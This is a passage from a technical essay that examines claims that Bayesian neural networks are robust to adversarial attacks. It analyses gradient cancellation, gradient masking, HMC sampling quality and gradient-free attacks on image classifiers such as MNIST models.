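Finite width alone is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the reflection argument applies to fully connected networks of any width. In an experiment with data on a line, Bortolussi and colleagues measured average normal gradients of 0.113, 0.054 and 0.048 for HMC networks with 16, 64 and 512 units, at an observation noise of 0.1. They interpreted the decline as convergence toward the infinite-width limit. If their prior gave all first-layer weights the same variance, the exact value was zero at all three widths, and the measured values are sampler error. Networks trained with SGD showed a similar decline, from 0.434 to 0.261 to 0.123, without any posterior averaging.

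### Zero loss on the whole manifold

The 2020 argument uses zero loss to eliminate the tangential gradient, which the cancellation does not remove.

A network can be highly accurate and still have a large tangential part in its gradient. Suppose its error along some path through the data is $0.01\sin(1000t)$. The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A small error guarantees a small gradient only if there is also a limit on how fast the function can vary. The HMC networks of 2020 also did not have small errors, since they misclassified about 5% of MNIST test digits.

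Zero loss is also impossible if the manifold connects two classes. If a continuous path of plausible images leads from a 4 to a 9, the probability that a continuous classifier assigns to 4 must pass through 0.5 somewhere along it, and the cross-entropy loss there is at least 0.69 whichever label is right. The zero-loss assumption can hold only if the classes form separate pieces with gaps between them.

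The later proof needs a linear subspace, and the linear subspace that contains all the digits also contains many images that are not digits. The tangential gradient can therefore lead to images that are not plausible digits, so it matters more than it would if it led only to other plausible digits.

### What the linear subspace leaves out

The smallest linear subspace containing a set of training images is their span, the set of all weighted sums of the images. The number of independent directions normal to it is the number of pixels minus the rank of the data matrix, whose rows are the images. Each pixel that is blank in all the images adds one normal direction. MNIST has many such "dead" pixels near the edges, according to *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Any other exact linear relation among the pixels would add another normal direction, but such relations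 are probably rare among the pixels that vary, because MNIST has 60,000 training images and only 784 pixels.

Neither robustness paper reports the rank for MNIST, but the number matters little because the attacker can leave the dead pixels alone. If 200 of the 784 pixels were dead, then in the linear example with weights of 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, attacking the other 584 would still move the output by 5.84, compared with 7.84 for all 784. Weighted sums of digits, with positive and negative weights, can closely approximate any pattern of faint speckle in the middle of the image. Such speckle is normal to the true set of digits but tangential to their span, so the theorem gives no protection against it. Colour photographs fill the whole frame, so their span may have no normal directions at all, in which case the theorem's condition holds trivially and its conclusion is empty.

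*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* shows that Bayesian averaging can do harm even on the dead pixels, where the cancellation is exact. The weights attached to these pixels keep their prior distribution, so if noise at test time makes the pixels non-zero, the weights add random amounts to the hidden units' inputs. An ordinary network at the peak of the posterior is unaffected by the dead pixels because the prior has pulled their weights to zero. The BNN therefore performs significantly worse than this network under Gaussian noise. The same happens for any linear dependence in the data, and so for every direction normal to the data's span.

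This may help explain why random noise harmed the HMC network so much in the 2020 experiments. It also fits a result on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where a single SGD network was more accurate than an average over HMC samples at high corruption intensities. Random corruptions test whether averaging makes a network generally insensitive to changes that move the input off the manifold, although they are not gradient attacks.

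The symmetry behind the exact result does not cover convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Each weight is applied to pen strokes as well as to the blank border, so the data constrain it. The HMC network that Feng and colleagues trained and successfully attacked was convolutional, so the exact finite-width cancellation may not have held for it.

### Whether local flatness is enough

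Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately even on a curved manifold, as long as it is nearly flat around the attacked input and only nearby training points influence the prediction.

A calculation on a circle supports this for local kernels. Let the data fill a circle of radius $R$, with noise-free target $\cos\theta$ at angle $\theta$, and let the kernel be $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ sets the kernel's range. At distance $\rho$ from the centre, the posterior mean is

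$$m(\rho,\theta) = \cos\theta\; e^{-(\rho^2-R^2)/2\ell^2}\; \frac{I_1(\rho R/\ell^2)}{I_1(R^2/\ell^2)},$$

where $I_1$ is a modified Bessel function. When $\ell$ is much smaller than $R$, the slope in the normal direction at a point with target 1 is about $-1/(2R)$. Functions sampled from the posterior have normal slopes of about $1/\ell$ there, in either direction. With $R = 10$ and $\ell = 1$, the average slope is $-0.05$ and the typical individual slope is 1, so averaging removes about 95% of it.

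The remaining gradient still matters in high dimensions. If a gradient of length 0.05 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 changes the output by $0.1 \times 28 \times 0.05 = 0.14$. With a budget of 0.3, the change is 0.42, on a scale where the two classes have targets of $+1$ and $-1$.

Their expectation is harder to justify for the kernels of wide neural networks, which are not local. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the kernel is proportional to

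$$\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\big(\sin\omega + (\pi-\omega)\cos\omega\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between the two inputs. Pixel values are never negative, so the angle between two images is at most 90 degrees. The bracket equals $\pi$ at zero degrees and 1 at 90. Even the most dissimilar images therefore keep 32% of the covariance they would have if they pointed in the same direction. The influence of distant training points may still cancel through the coefficients $a_i$, but this has to be shown for each dataset.

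### The prior

Carbone and colleagues state their theorem for a uniform prior over the weights. No such probability distribution exists even for a single unbounded weight, because its total probability would be infinite. With finitely many weights, Bayes' theorem can sometimes still produce a proper posterior, but not when a network can classify all the training data correctly. Doubling that network's last-layer weights keeps every label correct and raises the likelihood, so the likelihood stays high over a region of infinite volume. With infinitely many weights, equal volume can't even be defined in the usual way, because a cube in $n$ dimensions contains $2^n$ cubes of half its width, and each one's share of the volume falls to zero as $n$ grows.

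Carbone and colleagues note that practitioners use vague Gaussian priors instead and expect no major deviation unless the prior is too informative. A Gaussian is well defined, but it does not treat all networks that fit the data alike. If $w$ and $w'$ give the same outputs on the training data, the ratio of their posterior densities is the ratio of their prior densities:

$$\frac{p(w' \mid D)}{p(w \mid D)} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|w'\|^2 - \|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2}\Big),$$

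where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. The opposite network in the 2020 argument contains an extra local bump, and building it may take larger weights. If the squared length of the weight vector rises by 20 and $\alpha = 1$, the opposite network has about 1/22,000 of the original's density. With $\alpha = 10$, it has 90%. A wide prior therefore nearly equalises the densities, although the two functions may still occupy different volumes of weight space.

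But a wide prior also encourages saturation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* suggests that a large prior variance strongly favors confident classifiers, and that training data do not correct this preference in a flexible network. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC samples switched between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0. Feng and colleagues traced the zero gradients in the 2020 experiments to very large logits, which a wide prior makes more likely. Making the prior less informative, as the 2020 argument requires, can therefore make gradient masking worse. Neither robustness paper lists its prior variance among the hyperparameters, so readers cannot tell how far this applies to their experiments.

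### How close HMC comes to the posterior

Both proofs average over the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and three co-authors made the most thorough attempt to sample one for a modern network. They ran three HMC chains for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, and kept 720 samples. This took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

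$\hat R$ measures convergence by comparing the variance of samples pooled across chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains cover the same range. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most individual weights also had a low $\hat R$, but for some it was very large, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights.

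These predictions were for ordinary test images. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) evaluated the same samples on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, noticeably more than it varied within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two to every corruption tested. Chains that agree on the data can therefore disagree away from it, which is where the theorem depends on their behaviour.

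The chains in the robustness experiments were much less ambitious. Izmailov and his co-authors recommend that each iteration cover a trajectory of length $\tau = \pi\alpha/2$, where the length is the number of steps times the step size. The reason is easiest to see for a weight that the data do not constrain, whose posterior is its Gaussian prior. The simulated particle then swings back and forth like a pendulum, and successive samples have correlation $\cos(\tau/\alpha)$. At the recommended length the correlation is zero. For shorter trajectories, $n$ samples are worth about

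$$n\,\frac{1-\cos(\tau/\alpha)}{1+\cos(\tau/\alpha)} = n\tan^2\!\Big(\frac{\tau}{2\alpha}\Big)$$

independent ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the recommended length is 1.57, and the chains compare as follows:

| Experiment | Steps × step size | Length | Samples | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues, attacks | 10 × 0.005 | 0.05 | 750 | Under 1 |
| Bortolussi and colleagues, attacks | 20 × 0.025 | 0.5 | 250 | About 16 |
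| Feng and colleagues, new networks | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 | 100 | Under 1 |

The last column depends strongly on the prior. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first chain would be equivalent to about 49 independent samples and the third to about 1. The formula also leaves out rejected proposals and applies to single weights, whereas small changes in thousands of weights can alter a network's output considerably. Still, cancellation requires the chain to visit networks with opposite slopes, and a chain whose unconstrained weights barely move tends to keep the slopes it started with.

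In a fully connected network, the exact posterior of the dead pixels' weights is the prior, so comparing the sampled weights with the prior is a simple test of convergence. Neither group reports this test. If the samples for each weight cluster around its starting value instead of spreading out as the prior does, the chain has not converged in the directions where the theorem predicts exact cancellation.

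Of the three chains, the one run by Bortolussi and colleagues moves furthest per sample, and it produced the network that kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. This result would be expected if better sampling gave real protection. However, longer steps make the simulation less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 study, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% to 12.5% as the step size rose from 0.00001 to 0.0005. A small network may tolerate much longer steps, but without the acceptance rates we can't tell whether the chain with steps of 0.025 sampled the posterior well. Its low clean accuracy of 91.4% might come from poor sampling.

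### What mean-field variational inference loses

The cancellation can still occur under mean-field VI, even though it treats the weights as independent. The data term in the VI objective does not depend on the weights attached to a dead pixel, so at the optimum their fitted distribution is the prior, which is symmetric about zero. This is also the exact posterior for those weights.

For other normal directions, VI can give the slope the correct mean but too small a variance. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a linear model gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each with prior variance 1. The data determine only the sum of the weights, with a noise variance of, say, 0.01. In the exact posterior, the slope in the normal direction, $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt 2$, keeps its prior variance of 1. Mean-field VI gives each weight a variance of $1/101$, so the normal slope also has a variance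 of about 0.01, though its mean is still zero. The sampled models are therefore nearly identical, with hardly any normal slope for averaging to cancel.

In a non-linear network, the posterior can have several separate peaks, and VI usually fits only one. If the networks around that peak share a slope normal to the data manifold, averaging their gradients does not cancel it. In the CIFAR-10 study, samples from one HMC chain fell into three seemingly isolated regions of a two-dimensional slice through weight space, which a single Gaussian could not cover. Deep ensembles also matched HMC's predictions more closely than VI did.

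*Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more favourable to VI. It used HMC on small networks to show that even narrow deep networks have posterior peaks where the weights are roughly independent. With two or more hidden layers, a Gaussian with independent weights fit the HMC samples about as well as a Gaussian that included all the correlations. This counters the objection that VI cannot describe a peak accurately, but the gradients may cancel only if the other peaks are included too.

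### Attacks on the limit itself

One can also grant every assumption and attack the object in the proof. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a kernel regression, a weighted sum of kernel values. The simplest case is the inner-product kernel $K(x,x') = x \cdot x'$, for which

$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = w \cdot x, \qquad w = \sum_i a_i x_i.$$

The weight vector $w$ is a combination of training images, so it lies in their span and its normal component is exactly zero. All the theorem's conditions hold for any amount of data. Yet $m$ is a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of this type of function to 99.9% on MNIST with one step of FGSM, because the attack works within the span.

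The wide ReLU network partly shares this weakness. If we expand its kernel in powers of $\cos\omega$, the linear term makes up half the kernel's value when the two inputs point in the same direction. Half the prior variance of the network's output therefore comes from linear functions, but their share of the posterior variance depends on the data.

The evidence on the robustness of practical Gaussian-process classifiers is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite a 2018 attack by Kathrin Grosse and three co-authors on both the accuracy and the uncertainty of one such classifier. Bortolussi and colleagues cite later work, including a paper by Grosse, as empirical evidence that Gaussian processes are robust. Gaussian processes also require approximations to classify images, and Feng and colleagues note that these are not guaranteed to match the exact posterior.

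Gradient descent on a very wide network also leads to a kernel regression, but its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, differs from the one in the Bayesian posterior mean. An adversarial example for tangent kernel regression shows that an average over many networks trained from random starting points can be fooled, but the posterior mean has to be attacked separately. For fully connected networks, the tangent kernel also depends only on the inputs' lengths and inner products. If the data lie in a linear subspace, the average therefore has no gradient normal to it at points in the subspace either, and the attack must again work within the span of the data.

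Theorems about networks with random weights, such as those of Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd (2021), are further removed from trained networks. A random network is a single draw from the prior. In the simplest linear case, with $d$ pixels of size one and weights of variance $1/d$, the output has a typical size of 1 and FGSM moves it by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For 784 pixels, $\varepsilon \approx 0.045$ is enough to change a typical output's sign. The average over all such draws is zero at every input, so the fragility of one draw does not carry over to the average, and neither depends on training data.

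## Whether a zero average gradient makes a prediction robust

If the theorem's assumptions hold, the average gradient at an image is zero. Carbone and colleagues wrote that this "directly implies" the failure of any gradient-based attack. Feng and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model is robust only if it withstands every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker found it. A BNN could defeat every gradient-based attack and still have adversarial examples close to every image.

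In the 2020 results, random noise fooled the HMC network on digits where PGD had failed. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* treats this pattern as grounds for suspecting gradient masking, since random guesses should not give better directions than real gradients. Whether an attack fails and whether adversarial examples exist both depend on how the prediction behaves across all perturbations within the budget, which the gradient at a single point does not determine.

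### Two networks with opposite slopes

An example that neither side uses makes the difference concrete. Let the posterior consist of two equally likely networks, and let the attacker move the input a distance $t$ in one normal direction. There are two classes. The wrong class always has a logit of zero, and the two networks give the true class the logits

$$1 + 10t \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 10t.$$

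At $t = 0$, both networks give the true class a probability of 0.73, and their slopes are equal and opposite, so the average gradient is exactly zero. When $|t|$ exceeds 0.1, one of the networks misclassifies the input. The averaged probability still stays above one half at every distance, because the two logits always sum to 2, which puts the correct network's probability further above one half than the wrong network's is below it.

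Subtracting $25t^2$ from both logits leaves the gradient at $t = 0$ equal to zero. But the logits then add up to $2 - 50t^2$, so the average probability falls below one half once $t$ exceeds 0.2.

| Distance $t$ | Average, straight logits | Average, curved logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

If the attacker has a budget of 0.3, FGSM from $t = 0$ leaves the input unchanged in both cases because the gradient there is zero. PGD started at $t = 0.05$ finds a non-zero gradient in both cases and moves outward to $t = 0.3$. The BNN still classifies that point correctly when the logits are straight, so the prediction at $t = 0$ was robust as well as having a zero gradient. When the logits are curved, the BNN misclassifies the point, which means the zero gradient was masking an adversarial example.

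Robustness also depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.15, the curved BNN is robust too. Measuring the curvature at $t = 0$ would not be enough to tell the cases apart, because a second-order approximation to the straight case predicts that the answer will change at about $t = 0.23$, but it never changes.

Averaging the networks, as a BNN does, also matters. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied classifiers that draw one network at random for each prediction. At $t = 0.15$ in the straight case, such a classifier would be wrong half the time, while the BNN would always be right. For linear networks, they proved that PGD on the average loss can miss a successful perturbation, and that it can stop moving when the weighted slopes cancel. Their attack takes the networks one at a time, aims at each one's decision boundary, and keeps a new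 perturbation if it does not raise the average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of two networks seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under PGD, but they were less robust than the single network under the new attack.

This does not show that BNNs are vulnerable, because fooling one network out of many rarely changes the average. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also cite a 2021 result that is relevant to averages, which is that networks share few adversarial examples only if they are smooth and have different gradients. In the curved case, the slopes at $t = 0$ are as different as possible, but both networks are wrong from about $t = 0.48$.

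### How the average behaves off the manifold

A zero gradient would guarantee robustness if the curvature were also small enough. Suppose the predictive mean for the true class is 0.9, its gradient is zero, and its second derivative in any direction has magnitude below $\kappa$ everywhere within the budget. A perturbation $\delta$ can then lower the mean by at most $\kappa\|\delta\|^2/2$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1 per pixel, $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most 7.84, so the mean stays above 0.5 if $\kappa$ is below about 0.10. At a budget of 0.3, $\kappa$ would have to be below about 0.011.

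The theorem does not bound $\kappa$, because it covers only points on the manifold. Unless the data fill a ball around the image, it omits most of the inputs within the perturbation budget.

For some Gaussian processes, one can work out the rest. Let the data lie in a linear subspace, let $x$ be any point of it, and let $v$ be a normal direction of length 1. With the kernel $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, moving a distance $t$ along $v$ adds $t^2$ to the squared distance from every training point, so the posterior mean becomes

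$$m(x + tv) = e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\, m(x).$$

Moving the input normal to the subspace shrinks the score but never changes its sign, as in the earlier example with two training points. This holds at every $x$ in the subspace, so the predicted class depends only on the part of the perturbation that lies within the subspace, and moving in normal directions does not help an attacker, however large the budget. If the kernel is a function of the inner product of its two inputs, normal movement does not change the mean at all.

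The kernel of a wide ReLU network gives a weaker guarantee. Take one hidden layer without biases, and train on the point $(1, 0)$ with target $+1$ and the point $(-2, 0)$ with target $-1$, without noise. At height $t \ge 0$ above the second point, the posterior mean is

$$m(-2, t) = -1 + \frac{t}{2\pi} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{t}{2}.$$

The mean's slope at $t = 0$ is zero, as the theory predicts, and at $t = 1$ the mean has only risen to $-0.99$. But at about $t = 9$ it crosses zero and the predicted class changes. So a perturbation purely in a normal direction can produce an adversarial example even when the cancellation is perfect, but here the example's distance from the input is 4.5 times the input's distance from the origin, which is beyond any small perturbation budget.

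In these idealised cases, averaging gives real protection against small perturbations normal to the subspace. Any remaining weakness is to perturbations within the subspace, but for images these include the faint speckle discussed earlier.

### How attacks leave a flat point

An attack that starts at a point with an exactly zero gradient stays there. But with finite data, the average gradient usually has a tangential component, and taking its sign can push the input off the manifold. If the data lie on the line through the origin and $(2, 1)$, a tangential gradient is proportional to $(2, 1)$, so its sign vector is $\pm(1, 1)$, which points off the line. From the second step on, PGD therefore computes gradients at points that the theorem does not cover.

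Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the average normal slope across the plane for their regression problem with data on a line. For the limiting Gaussian process, the slope is zero on the line and non-zero elsewhere, where its size depends strongly on the assumed observation noise. The plots show that PGD would have a gradient to follow, but not that following it would cause an error. With the kernel $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, the normal slope is also non-zero off the subspace, yet the predicted class never changes.

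A random start immediately moves the attack off the manifold, which matters more in high dimensions than in the one-dimensional example. Suppose the score near an image is $1 - c\,(u\cdot\delta)^2$, where $u$ has length 1 and all 784 of its components have equal size. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel typically gives $u\cdot\delta$ a size of about 0.1. The best perturbation with the same budget gives it a size of 2.8, and so lowers the score 784 times as much. The model will therefore look robust to noise. But the gradient at the noisy point is $-2c\,(u\cdot\delta)\,u$, which has the right pattern of signs in all 784 pixels, so this one gradient is enough to find the best attack.

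Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, designed an attack for this kind of situation. They found that in networks trained to resist one-step attacks, the loss had become sharply curved near the images, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away. Their attack uses part of the budget for a small random step and the rest for a gradient step from the new point. It did significantly more damage than FGSM with the same total budget, even against ordinary networks. Masking does not require a small gradient, since one of the masked networks had a larger average gradient at the images than its ordinary counterpart (0.17 compared with 0.10).

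PGD from a single random start may miss adversarial examples when the loss surface is rough. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined training methods that add penalties on the logits. The resulting networks appeared robust to PGD with default settings, but PGD with many random restarts and tuned settings found adversarial examples. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. both used PGD with 15 iterations and one restart, which is too little to rule out this problem.

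### Gradients that are small but not zero

The average gradients of real networks are small but not zero, and both robustness papers acknowledge that a tiny gradient with meaningful signs could still guide FGSM. How much this helps the attacker depends on why the gradient is small.

If the average gradient is small because the networks' slopes cancel, even an attack that gets every gradient sign right has little first-order effect. With 784 gradient components of 0.0001 each, a budget of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.008. Any larger effect must come from curvature. A gradient can also be small because a network is extremely confident. For example, a single network with a true-class logit of $20 - 100t$ has a loss slope of about 0.0000002 at $t = 0$, yet FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowers the logit to $-10$ and causes a confident error. Plots of shrinking loss gradients do not distinguish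 these two cases, but the gradients of the averaged logits would.

Feng and colleagues advise evaluators to monitor the gradient and say that it should never vanish during an attack on accuracy. This is too strict as a general rule, since the straight-logit BNN has a zero gradient and is robust. The advice is still sensible in practice, because gradients averaged over a finite random sample of networks will almost never cancel exactly in every pixel. Long runs of exact zeros are therefore usually a sign of rounding, as with the saturated logits of the 2020 experiments.

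The tangential gradient is a separate matter, because cancellation does not remove it. In the regression problem on a line, the measurements by Bortolussi and colleagues for networks with 512 units were as follows, with an observation noise of 0.4 for HMC:

| Average slope | HMC | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to the line | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Along the line | 1.20 | 1.53 |

In both networks, the slope along the line is much larger than the normal slope, about 90 times as large for HMC and 12 times for SGD. At a point with these average slopes, FGSM would move the input straight along the line in either network. This move is not necessarily an attack, because the true function also changes along the line and the output should change with it. It is an attack where the network fits the data imperfectly and the loss rises. An image classifier that misclassifies 5% of clean digits has such places.

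### The argument that averaging changes the function

The best defense of the 2020 and 2022 papers is that averaging networks with opposite slopes produces a different function with different decision boundaries, whereas rounding the output probabilities only hides the gradient.

The curved example supports this even though its zero gradient is misleading at a budget of 0.3. A step of about 0.083 can fool each network on its own, but fooling the average takes a step of 0.2, more than twice as far. In the line problem, the largest normal slope among 70 test points was 0.249 with SGD and 0.036 with HMC, so the averaged function was much flatter across the line.

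First-order effects grow in proportion to the budget and second-order effects with its square, so removing the first-order part should help most when the budget is small. If first-order effects cancel in a BNN, it should be more robust than an ordinary network at small budgets, even if both fail at large ones. The results of Bortolussi and colleagues on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 fit this prediction, apart from the difference in clean accuracy. But Feng and colleagues found no significant advantage for their BNNs at small budgets.

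However, the network Feng and colleagues trained with HMC probably did not have a near-zero average gradient. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM alone cut its accuracy on MNIST to about 21%. They also tested it on an equal mix of clean digits and digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, letting it reject its most uncertain predictions. Its accuracy, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, was 99.95%, which is possible only if it classified roughly 90% or more of the noisy digits correctly. A random perturbation of comparable size was thus almost harmless, so FGSM did its damage by using the signs of the gradient at the original image. The network is good evidence that practical HMC can leave a useful gradient, but it is little evidence of how robust a BNN would be if the gradient did cancel.

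### Measurements that could separate protection from masking

The most direct measurement would compute the predictive mean at increasing distances from an image, out to the edge of the perturbation budget. Two useful directions are the gradient of a single network sampled from the posterior, which is large even when the gradients cancel in the average, and an adversarial direction computed on an ordinary network. Random directions are not enough, for the reason given by the 784-pixel example. If the mean starts flat and then drops below the decision threshold, the zero gradient was masking an adversarial example. If the mean stays high in every direction tried, the evidence for robustness is stronger, though only a bound over the whole budget would prove it.

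Tramèr and colleagues made measurements of this kind on ordinary image classifiers. They plotted the loss over a plane spanned by the signs of the gradient and an adversarial direction taken from another network. They also compared one-step with iterative attacks on 1,000 test images. On a standard network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the highest loss the iterative attack found, compared with 7% on the masked version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was 0.13 on the standard network and 0.02 on the masked one. These measurements can all be made on the predictive mean of a BNN. Bortolussi and colleagues examined gradients off the manifold only in the two-dimensional problem and did not measure curvature on images, though other groups may have done so.

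In their attacks on MNIST, PGD lowered the HMC network's accuracy by only about one percentage point more than FGSM did. This small gap is indirect evidence against the simplest form of masking. If the average were flat at each image and dropped sharply nearby, PGD's extra steps should have done much more damage, provided PGD got away from the flat point. However, saturated logits could produce the same gap, because PGD would then have had no gradient to follow at any step.

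## What gradient-free attacks, transferred attacks and certified bounds show

A flat loss surface stops both FGSM and PGD, so comparing them cannot establish that a BNN is robust. Athalye and colleagues listed other symptoms of gradient masking, and a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and others, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommends similar checks. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attacker who sees only the outputs should not beat one who has the weights. Random noise should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Accuracy should fall to chance or below once the perturbation budget is large enough.

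### Warning signs in the published results

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the test with large budgets has a natural endpoint at 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no model can exceed 10% accuracy on these images, so an attack that leaves a higher accuracy at this budget has missed adversarial examples. Bortolussi and colleagues report accuracies at only one budget per dataset, so readers cannot apply the test to their networks. The corrected attack by Feng and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the 2020 type of HMC network to 2.19% at a budget of 0.3.

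In the 2020 results, the one-step attack (FGSM) beat the iterative one (PGD) for VI on Fashion-MNIST. Noisy gradients can produce this symptom even without rounding errors. If the gradient's signs are random at every step and PGD takes 15 steps of a tenth of the budget each, the steps partly cancel, and a typical pixel ends up only about $\sqrt{15}/10 \approx 0.39$ of the budget from where it started. FGSM moves every pixel by the whole budget. This could explain why PGD did less damage than random noise in 2020, but not why FGSM also did less damage than noise to the HMC network on MNIST.

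### Attacks that use only the outputs

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) compared attackers with and without gradients in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They reasoned that if a BNN's average gradient vanishes, an attacker should try methods that do not need it, and they adapted three such methods.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from outputs alone. For each pixel $j$, the attacker raises and lowers the pixel by a small amount $h$ and computes

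$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \;\approx\; \frac{L(x + h e_j) - L(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ changes only that pixel. A full estimate for an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries, and FGSM or PGD can then use it like an ordinary gradient.

Yuan and colleagues' second method trains an ordinary network on the BNN's predictive distributions and runs gradient attacks on this surrogate. They call it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the name Athalye and colleagues gave to replacing a non-differentiable step, but it closely resembles the substitute-network attack of Papernot and colleagues.

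The third method is a genetic algorithm, which doesn't estimate gradients. It draws random perturbations within the budget and scores each by the loss it causes. It then picks random pairs, keeps the one with the higher loss from each pair, combines those it kept, mutates some of the results and repeats.

Yuan and colleagues attacked networks trained with HMC, mean-field VI and three approximations that need less computation, including SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 units and at least 95% clean accuracy. The Fashion-MNIST networks had two hidden layers and clean accuracies between 80% and 90%. Perturbations were limited to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, PGD took five steps, and each accuracy came from 500 test images.

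On MNIST, the HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that survived PGD, lowering worst-case accuracy to roughly 57%. The surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD, although it never queried the BNN while perturbing an image. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for the HMC networks.

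These results establish gradient masking for the HMC networks at the same budgets the robustness papers used. The small number of PGD steps is unlikely to be the main reason, because five steps also cut the accuracy of the SWAG networks on MNIST to about 10%. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD was also slightly better than the genetic algorithm against every approximation except HMC.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the remaining 57% is still well above the accuracy that ordinary networks usually keep. But it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a genetic algorithm searches a 784-dimensional space inefficiently. Bortolussi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that BNNs resist gradient-free attacks. The study supports that reading relative to ordinary networks, but its main finding was that gradient-free attacks fool HMC networks on images where PGD fails.

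### Why ZOO is a poor test for masking

ZOO did about as well as PGD against the HMC networks on MNIST, so it missed many of the adversarial examples that the genetic algorithm found. This is unsurprising, because ZOO estimates the same gradient that PGD uses. It does so from the differences between outputs for nearby images, and these are also close to zero if the networks' gradients cancel.

Saturation also makes ZOO fail. Suppose 80 of 100 saturated networks vote for "7", so the predictive mean is 0.80. Changing one pixel by 0.0001 will almost certainly change no votes, so ZOO measures a slope of zero. The genetic algorithm's candidates change every pixel by up to 0.1. If a candidate switches three votes away from "7", the mean drops to 0.77, and the algorithm can keep that candidate and build on it.

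ZOO can fail where an attacker with the weights succeeds. In 32-bit arithmetic, the winning class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. If the ZOO attacker computes the cross-entropy loss from the returned probability of the true class, the loss is exactly zero on both sides of the pixel change, so the estimated gradient is zero. An attacker with the weights can use the usual formula for the gradient of the softmax, which keeps small non-zero entries until the lead reaches about 104.

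Bortolussi and colleagues chose ZOO because earlier work had shown it to be effective against networks with obfuscated or vanishing gradients. ZOO helps when a model contains a step that software cannot differentiate, or when the gradient code is wrong but the loss is informative. It helps little when the loss is flat. Their finding that HMC networks resist ZOO better than ordinary ones therefore adds little to the PGD results. They did not report running the genetic algorithm on these networks.

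The ZOO experiment also reused the attack strengths from the paper's large FGSM experiment. These strengths differed between training methods, so the size of the differences in the ZOO plots is hard to interpret.

Random-search attacks and decision-based attacks would be more informative. Square, a random-search attack, repeatedly changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it raises the loss. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, so they do not depend on the loss. Yuan, Bortolussi, Feng and their respective colleagues used neither kind. Feng and colleagues recommend testing models that withstand PGD with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes Square, but PGD broke all their BNNs, so they did not need it.

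*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compares Square with gradient attacks on a related class of random networks. The randomness in these networks comes from Gaussian noise added to the activations of one layer, not from a posterior. On Fashion-MNIST at an attack strength of 0.16, the best noise model kept 33% accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and 75% under Square. The gradient attack was much stronger, so this comparison gives no sign of masking. However, the paper's description of the attacks does not mention averaging gradients over several draws of the noise. If each gradient came from a single draw, an averaged attack might lower the 33%, as it lowered the accuracy of Adv-BNN.

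Noise also interferes with random search. An attacker comparing two candidate images needs to know which one lowers the averaged prediction more, but a BNN that draws new networks for each query returns a slightly different average each time. If the true-class probability varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 50 networks still has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A fair test of a BNN with Square or a genetic algorithm should therefore use the same networks for all queries, or average over many more, and then check the final images with newly drawn networks.

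### Attacks transferred from a single network

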